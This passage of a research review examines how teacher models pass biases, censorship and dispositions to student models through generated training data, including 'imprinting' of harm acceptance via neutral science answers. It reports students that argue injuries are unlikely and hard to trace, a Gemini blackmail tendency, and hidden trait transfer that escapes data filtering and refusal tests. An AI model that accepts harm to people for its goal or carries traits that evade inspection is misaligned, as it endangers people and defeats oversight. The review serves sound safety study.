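| Contrastive, single, explicit | The better of two dentists at one clinic, a man and a woman |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The better of two software engineers, a woman of 20 with an Arabic background and a man of 40 with a Chinese one |
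| Contrastive, implicit | The better of two painters, Fatima and Carlos |

A seventh, neutral request named only the profession. In the culture experiments, the model either answered survey questions in the role of such a person or decided which of two people would agree more with a statement.

### What happened to women, men and job candidates

On 1,800 test biographies, half of them about women, adding generated data made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. This held for every bias type and ratio. The difference between men and women has a p-value of about $10^{-14}$, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference.

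Contrastive requests lowered accuracy for women more than contextual ones. Across all the gender tasks, the contrastive explicit and contextual implicit types did the most harm. Li and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a stereotype quickly from a direct comparison, while a name has a subtler effect. But the printed request for the contextual implicit type doesn't mention a profession, so unreliable labels may account for some of its effect on classification.

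In the salary task, the model read a biography and recommended annual pay in dollars. After training on generated data, it recommended higher pay for both sexes, but for every bias type except contrastive implicit, the increase was larger for men. The test for a gap between men and women gave a p-value of 0.0047. A developer who checked only whether women's recommended salaries had fallen would have missed the gap.

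In the hiring test, the model read that eight candidates, a man and a woman from each of the four cultures, had similar qualifications, and then chose one by name. It made 60 choices for each profession. Training on generated data made it choose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often.

The neutral request produced the largest disparities in hiring, which is the most worrying result for ordinary instruction data because a developer who asks a teacher for "a biography of a nurse" has no reason to expect bias. Li and colleagues blame the gender imbalance in the generated biographies. But Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, so a student that simply favoured the more common sex would have favoured women. The content of the biographies may matter more than the number about each sex, for instance if Llama writes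 about women in a more uniform way than real biographies do.

### Cultural tasks

The culture tests covered 16 public datasets in which the model had to detect content such as insults or spam. Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by how closely they relate to bias. On loosely related tasks, such as detecting spam or vulgar language, using 10 or 20% generated data generally improved the scores for all four cultures. On directly related tasks, such as detecting homophobia or prejudice against a group, even small shares of generated data lowered the scores, and larger shares lowered them further.

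The same generated data can therefore improve a content filter's overall score while making it worse at recognising prejudice. The division between loosely and directly related tasks is rough. A Spanish dataset built to identify misogyny counts as loosely related because the model used it to detect offensive language, while a Portuguese dataset about misogyny counts as directly related. The evidence for the harm (p of about $10^{-23}$) is also much stronger than the evidence for the benefit (p of about 0.013).

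The model also wrote stories about characters with names from each culture, and Li and colleagues counted the negative adjectives. The share of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters at every ratio but rose for Arabic characters at 20% and 50%. The p-value for the change in the Arabic stories was 0.044. In a study with this many comparisons, a few results of that strength will appear by chance, so the evidence from the stories is weaker than the evidence on detecting prejudice.

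### Repeated rounds and other models

Li and colleagues also repeated the training over several rounds, each time mixing 3,600 human-written biographies with the model's own neutral ones at a ratio of 50%. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round. The model increasingly favored Spanish candidates over Arabic ones. Its accuracy at naming professions eventually declined for men as well.

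The mixture formula predicts the opposite, but only for requests the human data covers. The human-written biographies came with professions but no salaries, so they couldn't correct the salary recommendations. That doesn't explain the decline in naming professions, which the human data did cover. Li and colleagues suggest that the model comes to rely too heavily on certain features or on past errors.

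Other models shifted in different directions. With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers used a much larger set of 89,600 biographies and replaced half with generated ones. Its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and it chose fewer men for jobs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also shifted towards women. Four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, shifted towards men, and the salary gap generally grew with model size.

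Li and colleagues think that alignment training may have made GPT-4o-mini favour historically underrepresented groups, and that generated data strengthened this tendency. This may be part of the explanation, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had alignment training. The results fit a simpler pattern, in which a model trained on its own text moves further in the direction it already leaned. If so, developers have to test each model rather than assume that generated data will favour men.

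These experiments differ from the usual use of instruction data. Most of the bias came from requests that mentioned gender or culture, with the neutral request as the main exception. The model also learned from its own output, so the tests do not show how much bias a small student picks up from a stronger teacher. The training set seems to have stayed the same size at every ratio. If so, a higher ratio also meant fewer human-written examples, and some of the decline may come from losing those.

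The experiment didn't include a preference stage after the fine-tuning either. Ordinary human feedback might not have narrowed the salary gap, because a rater who sees one recommendation at a time can't tell that the model would have recommended a higher salary for a similar man.

### Three mismatches and three remedies

Li and colleagues propose three mismatches to explain the harm. The first is between the model's values and people's. When Llama answered survey questions as someone from a given culture, its answers differed from those of real respondents, and the difference was larger for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. The second is between groups in the generated data, such as the surplus of women's biographies. The third is between generated and human-written texts, which mostly formed separate clusters in the model's internal representation.

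They call this a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. The clusters almost coincided for survey answers written in the role of a described person, yet such data still harmed performance, so a visible difference between the texts is not necessary for harm. The researchers designed one remedy for each mismatch:

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it worked best | Where it did little |
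|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sentence before each generated text says that it may contain bias | Naming women's professions, salary recommendations | Hiring at ratios above 5%, most cultural tasks |
| Masking | A placeholder replaces names and cultural labels, and neutral words replace "he" and "she" | Ratios of 5%, explicit comparisons | Implicit bias, higher ratios |
| Extra loss term | Training pulls the average representation of generated text towards that of real text | Hiring and salary recommendations, explicit comparisons | Survey answers where only the chosen option differs |

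The warning depends on the model recognising the bias once someone points it out, which may be why it worked better for gender than for culture. Masking removes the label but leaves the rest of the description, and it can remove context the model needs. In GPT-4o-mini, which had disadvantaged men, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates, but a gap between the sexes remained.

The extra loss term is

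$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{P_o}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the model's internal vector for a question and answer, $P_o$ is the distribution of the original data, and $P_a$ that of the generated data. The term compares only averages. Suppose generated biographies of women differ from real ones in one direction, and generated biographies of men differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two errors cancel in the average, so the loss is zero although both groups are wrong. The term also has little to work with when a real and a generated example share the same long question and differ only in a one-letter answer. At a ratio of 50%, it still left salary recommendations slightly behind the model without generated data for two of the bias types.

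The p-values for the three remedies lie between 0.02 and 0.05, which is weak evidence that they work, given the number of conditions tested. No remedy worked across all tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that for subtle biases, developers also need to take care when generating the data.

### Whether students inherit safeguards

A developer might instead remove the bias from the teacher and hope that the student inherits the improvement. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested this on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a few categories. The biases were shortcuts in the training data. A model trained on bird photographs, for example, can learn that water in the background means a waterbird, and then misclassify a waterbird standing on land. In text, a model may conclude that one sentence follows from another just because they share words.

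Cheng and colleagues trained teacher models both in the ordinary way and with eight methods for discouraging shortcuts, then trained student models to match the teachers' output scores. The experiments covered four model families in five sizes. They measured reliance on shortcuts by the "spurious gap", which is accuracy on ordinary examples minus accuracy on hard examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

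Students usually lost some of the protection. They lost the most when they were much smaller than the teacher, and the least when the two were close in size. A bigger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The students' inner layers resembled their teachers' on ordinary examples, but the middle and later layers diverged on hard ones.

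Some students did solve hard examples that their teachers got wrong. On average, though, distillation gave almost the same accuracy on hard examples as applying the protective method directly to a model of the student's size, and higher accuracy on ordinary ones. Cheng and colleagues describe the distilled models as more biased because the gap between their ordinary and hard scores was wider, but here the gap widened mostly because the ordinary scores improved.

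Three changes preserved more of the protection. One was better training data, with filtered generated examples for the text tasks and equal numbers from each subgroup for the images. Another was distillation in steps, in which each student teaches a slightly smaller one. The last was to start the student from the teacher's own weights, or from its first few layers if the student was smaller. The table gives the average difference between teacher and student in points, so lower numbers are better:

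| Method | Ordinary examples | Hard examples | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better training data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is inconsistent with the other two. If a student does 5.1 points worse than its teacher on ordinary examples and 7.3 points worse on hard ones, its gap between the two should be 2.2 points wider than the teacher's, not 12.7. Even if the averages ignore the direction of each difference, the figure should not exceed about 12.4. The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, with better data helping most, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences.

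These were not chat models trained on instructions, and most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with prejudice. The findings still suggest a risk for instruction data, because a student learns its teacher's behaviour best on inputs like those in its training set, while safeguards matter most on unusual inputs. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also warns that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance scores miss. A developer who has made a teacher fairer therefore has to test the student separately.

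### Political slant from ordinary teachers

A student model can pick up a political slant even if nobody prompts its teacher for biased text. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that their WildChat students became neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, tended to refuse or avoid taking sides. Their Alpaca students' supportive answers may likewise come from a general tendency to agree, which looks like a political opinion when the topic is immigration.

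The developer of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published the training data for every stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted the left- and right-leaning documents in that data. The instruction data had 6.29 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 4.47 in the preference data and between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining collections. Political content made up 2.46% of the later data, compared with an average of 5.4% in pretraining.

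The stances in the data also correlated with those of the models, at an average of 0.88 across policy issues. But the base model already leaned in the same direction before any fine-tuning. The instruction data may have strengthened a slant that pretraining had created, and the correlation can't show by how much.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives fine-tuning a larger role. It placed models on a scale built from American voters' answers. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were near the centre, while their instruction-tuned versions scored around −2.75 on the 2022 scale, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06.

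The two studies may disagree about base models because they measured them differently. A base model that answers survey questions almost at random scores near the centre, whatever slant its longer texts have. The comparison between base and tuned models also includes the effects of all fine-tuning, including on human preference data, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from generated answers.

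Repeated training on generated text can also make political content milder. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained models over several generations on tweets by United States senators and on the models' own imitations of those tweets. The generated tweets stayed political but drifted towards milder positions, and the drift was larger when the human tweets were more extreme. By contrast, Li and colleagues' salary gap grew over the rounds. Both results are possible if each round moves the data closer to the model's own tendencies, which can be more or less extreme than the human data.

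DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has a strong political bias that hardly reached the smaller models trained on its output. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests, all of which R1 censored by refusing to answer or giving a stock pro-government reply. The researchers had already removed questions that any of three American models flagged as harmful. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples from R1 censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of these 10,030 questions.

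This is probably because DeepSeek's training examples rarely touched on these subjects. To test how easily the censorship could spread, the researchers added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. With 10 censored answers in the data, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, or about 3% of the data, it censored 95.5%.

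The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added answers did not cover. Replacing the final text of the 10 censored answers with one fixed refusal raised the censorship rate on Taiwan from 82% to 98.5%, perhaps because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed as the researchers added censored answers. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the student solved 84.6% when trained without R1's censored answers and 81.2% when trained with 30 of them, so a developer who checked only such scores would have had little reason to suspect censorship.

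## Experiments in which neutral tasks pass on a teacher's dispositions

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's behavioural traits from generated data whose meaning has nothing to do with those traits. If a teacher's answers to neutral questions can change a student's values, a developer can't prevent bias inheritance just by reading the generated data and deleting whatever looks slanted. That check could catch the censored answers about Taiwan and the biographies that set a man against a woman, because their slant was visible in the text.

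Most controlled tests of subliminal learning had used the same model, or closely related models, as teacher and student. Tang and Yen tested whether a teacher's correct answers to science questions can pass on a readiness to accept harm to a student from a different model family. They call the resulting shift in the student's behaviour imprinting.

### Science answers from harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers

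Tang and Yen trained copies of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They made one copy of each more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another less willing. They also made a control copy by similar training on trivial matters such as the order of items in a list.

The change was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model manages an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. A delivery manager, for instance, can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the safe option. The unaltered Qwen3-32B took the safe option 50.6% of the time, the harm-accepting copy 24.9% and the harm-avoiding copy 56.3%. The copies' scores on knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly.

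The main experiment had four steps:

1. All four versions of a teacher answer 16,364 science and technology questions, reasoning step by step.
2. A program keeps only the questions that every version answered correctly at least once. For Qwen3-32B this left 6,943.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the correct answers of one teacher: the unaltered, the harm-accepting or the harm-avoiding one.
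4. The student takes the ManagerBench test, again reasoning before it answers.

The three training sets for each teacher family contain the same questions, only correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. A filter for accuracy or harmful content would have passed all of them. The table gives each student's harm avoidance in per cent, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two |
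|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

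In the delivery scenario, two Granite students listed nearly the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher then argued that the injuries were unlikely, hard to trace to the system and accepted elsewhere in the industry, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the slower routes.

The Mistral teachers passed on much less, and almost nothing to Granite. The two Mistral copies differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen copies (31.4), so a weaker alteration doesn't explain the result. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

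The effect persisted when four of the students were retrained twice more with different random seeds. The two new runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. For both models, the gap in the table is the highest of the three runs, and the averages are about 23 and 20 points, respectively.

The students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became more cautious where nobody could get hurt. In scenarios that put only property at risk, Granite chose the pragmatic option 94.7% of the time before training and 81.7% afterwards. Training changed how the student balanced caution against results rather than giving it a finer concern for people.

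Refusal rates did not differ consistently between the students of the two altered teachers. But training on science answers changed how often students complied with harmful requests, whichever Qwen teacher had written the answers. On one set of requests, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 34% to between 41% and 49%, and Granite's fell from 33% to between 22% and 25%. A developer who tested only refusals would have seen these changes but would not have detected the imprinting.

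Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and in 35.8% after training with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. The teacher wrote none of the training text, so inspecting the teacher's writing could not have revealed the transfer.

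### The few words on which the teachers differ

Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced subliminal learning in number sequences to what they call divergence tokens. To find these in the science answers, Tang and Yen gave both altered teachers the same beginning of an answer and compared their most probable next tokens. A token in the answer counts as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicts it and the other teacher predicts a different one.

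About 2% of positions met this test. The most frequent tokens at these positions were articles, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the 40 most frequent for either teacher related to harm or safety. The same word could be a divergence token in one place and not in another, so deleting suspicious words from the data would not have worked. "How", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the other teacher's.

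When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the gap between the students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. When they left out the same number of random positions, the gaps were 27.1 and 26.1. The result for Granite is convincing, since 9.5 is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs. The fall for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because one of its ordinary runs produced a gap of 18.7.

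Leaving out the divergence tokens had removed most of the effect in number sequences, but a large part of it remained in the science answers. The method is also hard to use as a safeguard, because a developer needs a second teacher with a contrasting disposition to locate the tokens.

### Rewriting the answers

A developer might instead have another model rewrite the teacher's answers, to keep their meaning but remove the teacher's wording. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, give a reason to doubt that meaning is what passes on a disposition. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, removed any with words related to the animal, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano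 on 10,000 of the rest.

The student of a teacher instructed to prefer dolphins named them as its favourite animal 19.1 points more often than the student of a teacher without that instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and below 4 for three other animals. Training on paraphrases of insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student and tested nothing related to safety. Their experiment therefore shows that checking content can fail, but not that it would fail for more serious traits.

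Tang and Yen borrowed the paraphrasing instruction and had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than students of the harm-accepting teacher, whichever model did the rewriting. The gap ranged from about 4 points, when Ministral learned from its own rewriting, to more than 20. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63–66% of the words taken from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6–12% of words picked at random.

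Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose by about 10 points when it learned from the unaltered teacher's original answers, but fell by 14.5 points when it learned from Ministral's rewrites of them. Ministral itself avoids harm in only 14% of scenarios, so it probably acted as a second teacher.

### What later preference training can repair

Stopping after supervised fine-tuning would matter less if a preference stage couldn't correct an inherited disposition anyway. Tang and Yen tested this on students of the unaltered and the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B. For "generic" preference training, they used DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and marked the safer answer as preferred. For "targeted" training, they used 5,000 pairs that GPT-5.6 had written about dilemmas like those in ManagerBench. The table again gives harm avoidance in per cent:

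| Student | Later training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic DPO | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted DPO | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Generic DPO | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted DPO | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |

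Preference training made every student more harm-avoiding, and it had a much larger effect on Granite. With it, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's student did without preference training. Whether this counts as a repair depends on what the developer wants, because generic DPO made Granite safer overall but the choice of teacher still made a difference.

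The mathematics of the preference stage may explain why a difference remains. In the ideal solution of the penalised objective, the rewards multiply the student's existing odds of choosing a safe option A over a harmful option B. Suppose one student chooses A 50% of the time and another 25%, and the reward triples the odds for both. They then choose A 75% and 50% of the time, so the gap is still 25 percentage points. Larger multipliers narrow the gap but never fully close it. If the reward multiplies the original odds by 27, for example, the students choose A about 96% and 90% of the time.

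Generic DPO also had the drawback of making the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student less pragmatic when only property was at risk. It took the pragmatic option in 75.4% of those scenarios, down from 92.7%. Refusal tests would not have revealed the remaining tendency to accept harm. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student carried out 20.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench before generic DPO and 4.0% afterwards. The unaltered teacher's student carried out more of them (7.0%) but accepted less harm on ManagerBench.

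Tang and Yen report that the remaining differences are statistically significant, but their test accounts only for random variation among scenarios, not in training. Retraining a student with a different seed could alone change harm avoidance by up to 9 points. The remaining difference exceeds that for Qwen2.5-7B (12.8 points) but not for Granite (7.0 points).

The experiment also provides little evidence about human feedback itself. Tang and Yen do not say how much people contributed to the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. The title of the paper that introduced the dataset includes "human preference", but that doesn't show whether a model helped with the labelling. The pairs were also fixed in advance, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers from its own line of models and covered more than six times as many requests. A full preference stage on the student's own decisions might repair more.

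Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers from the same dataset made all four students far less safe. Each one's harm avoidance fell below 8%, and each carried out at least 60% of HarmBench's requests. Their accuracy on science questions also dropped, so the new answers may have overwritten much of what the students had learned.

Mixing the data during distillation was more successful. When half the answers came from the unaltered teacher and half from the harm-accepting one, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 47.4% of scenarios, about as often as when it learned from the unaltered teacher alone. The average of the rates for students trained on each teacher alone was 38.3%. Granite needed three quarters of its answers from the unaltered teacher to avoid harm about as often as when it learned from that teacher alone. Mixing helps only a developer who has another teacher without the fault, or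 who has several and doesn't know which one is faulty.

### How neutral text can carry a preference

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, can push the model's behaviour in one direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" affects a teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. They compare

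$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the original model's activations, $s$ for the instruction and $x$ for a request to continue a sequence of numbers. The first vector is the change the instruction makes in the teacher, and the second is the change training makes in the student.

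As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. When they cancelled it in the trained student, more than half of the learned behaviour disappeared. On this account, the vector changes both the numbers the teacher tends to write and its answers about animals, so a student that adopts the vector to predict the numbers better also acquires the preference for cats.

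The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Among 16 animals, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that could not make the original model name them, and preferences for these four did not transfer either.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, places the link in the model's output layer instead. Each token has its own vector in that layer, and training that makes one token more probable also makes tokens with similar vectors more probable. When Madl edited the layer so that the vector for the trait's token no longer resembled its neighbours, hidden transfer fell almost to zero. A random edit of the same kind had no effect. The two accounts could both be true, because Madl studied single tokens in smaller models, and a preference might be transmitted in both ways.

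Neither account explains imprinting well. Blank and colleagues expect transfer to fail between different models, because the same vector means different things in each. Yet Granite, which IBM developed separately, picked up Qwen3-32B's disposition. The kind of text may matter. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which transfer between models was possible when requests covered a wide range of subjects. Worked science answers are ordinary reasoned prose, which could show a general habit, such as how much weight to give a small quantity, in a way that any model can learn. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

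### When transfer fails

Subliminal learning can disappear when the training method changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) link it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

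Nief and colleagues found that the surrounding prompt also matters. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with an opening line saying it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, the student named wolves up to 98% of the time. With Qwen's default line, it named wolves in about 1% of answers, less often than before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that most of these conditions are not strict requirements. They produced the effect in the very small Pythia-160M, with full fine-tuning and with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found not to work. The effect also occurred between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by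 35 points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Swapping the teacher and student could change the result greatly, which may be related to the uneven results with Mistral's teachers.

Tang and Yen trained their students only with LoRA, so it remains open whether imprinting also occurs when all the weights are trained, as large developers often do. The effect did carry over from science questions to ManagerBench's scenarios, which look nothing like them. It also needed fairly few examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands. Tang and Yen used fewer than 7,000, though each was a long worked answer.

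### From altered teachers to ordinary ones

Ordinary teacher models differ in ability, style and much else, and any of these differences could explain why their students differ. Tang and Yen avoided this problem by altering copies of one model and keeping only questions that all the copies answered correctly. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a teacher's disposition can pass through neutral answers. It does not show how often ordinary teachers pass on a disposition, or how strongly.

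The alteration may also have left traces in the teachers' answers that an ordinary teacher's answers would lack. Tang and Yen trained the teachers on 22 pairs of short sentences about decisions, and list ten words whose role as divergence tokens differed most between the teachers. At least eight of the ten appear in those sentences in some form. For example, the harm-accepting teacher had learned to "round the risk down" and to treat "spread harm as lighter", and both "round" and "spread" are among the words listed for it. Some of what the students absorbed may have been traces of these sentences.

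Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also find that the method used to alter a teacher affects what the student learns. Students of a teacher altered with a steering vector imitated the vector, but students of a teacher altered by a prompt did not. The result for prompts fits poorly with Blank and colleagues' account, and is another reason not to assume that a disposition acquired in ordinary training would pass on in the same way.

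Tang and Yen's unaltered teachers offer more direct evidence. Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and Mistral-Small in 36.8%. Each of the three students avoided harm more often after learning from Qwen3-32B than after learning from Mistral-Small, by 14 to 19 points. This is consistent with imprinting by ordinary teachers, but Qwen's answers also improved the students' science scores more, so better reasoning may account for part of the difference. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini also suggest that ordinary teachers imprint their dispositions. The teachers had not been altered for the purpose, and changing who wrote the answers removed a tendency to blackmail.

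Harm avoidance can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. In a pilot, Tang and Yen trained a model to respond to statements unrelated to safety or personality. After training, it accepted the harm in 65% of high-harm scenarios when it answered immediately, up from 47%, and in 44% when it reasoned first, up from 38%. Part of what looks like an ordinary teacher's disposition may therefore be a habit of answering in a certain form.

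Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing a teacher's dispositions before using its answers may still work where inspecting the data fails. Tang and colleagues found that such a test can mislead. They gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it, either at the start or at the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but teachers trained with the statement at the start passed on much less of the preference. It is safer to test the student itself, on decisions as well as refusals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that infers a hidden trait from a student's weights. It identified the trait in nearly every student trained for the study, but those traits were topics and preferences, such as a favourite animal, which are easier to name than a readiness to accept harm.

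## Comparisons with what people say they value

Almost everyone would fault a model that accepted injuries in exchange for faster deliveries. On many other questions people disagree, and no answer counts as the right one. A developer can still ask a model and a sample of people the same questions and compare the distributions of their answers. This comparison tests whose values a teacher model's data would pass on, which win rates and harm scores do not measure.

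### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave a model each question with lettered options and treated the probabilities it assigned to the letters as its distribution of opinions. For people, the distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, among all Americans or within one of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

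The researchers number the options in order and compute the Wasserstein distance, $W$. This is the smallest amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps, to turn one distribution into the other. The agreement between distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

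where $N$ is the number of options for the question. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a scale of four, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two views and a teacher always gives the majority view. The distance is 0.4 and the agreement is 0.6. If a developer collects 1,000 of the teacher's answers to such questions, all of them express the majority view, and a student that imitates them perfectly always gives that view too. A reviewer who reads the answers one by one finds nothing wrong, because each expresses a view that most people hold. But the views of the other 40% are missing, and they would have made up about 400 of 1,000 answers written by a representative sample of people.

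On this measure, a model that picks between the two views by tossing a coin is only 0.1 away from the population and scores 0.9, well above the teacher that picks the majority's opinion. A perfect score isn't always a sensible aim. Santurkar and colleagues call their test a probe rather than a benchmark because a model that matched people exactly would also match their racism. An answer that explains both views might serve users better than a random choice between them, but a multiple-choice question can't record it.

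### Opinion surveys put to models

Santurkar and colleagues surveyed nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now of historical interest. Each of the 60 groups agreed more closely with the American public as a whole than any of the models did. Most of the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change. The table gives the agreement of three OpenAI models with three political groups:

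| Model | Training | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (small) | Pretraining only | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| davinci (large) | Pretraining only | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with human feedback | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with people who were liberal, well paid and well educated, a group that resembles the labellers described in the InstructGPT paper. AI21's tuned model did not shift toward this group. All the models, including those that had only been pretrained, represented people over 65 poorly, so the shortage of older labellers can't fully explain that result.

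Text-davinci-003 also agreed less with liberals than davinci did. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. When Santurkar and colleagues gave more weight to each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of liberals and moderates. It reproduced the typical liberal opinion without the variation among liberals. Text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's training data, but the study did not test Alpaca itself.

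The higher scores of ada and davinci may be partly due to the coin-toss effect, so they are weak evidence that pretrained models represent people better. The sharpness of text-davinci-003's answers is stronger evidence because the researchers observed it directly.

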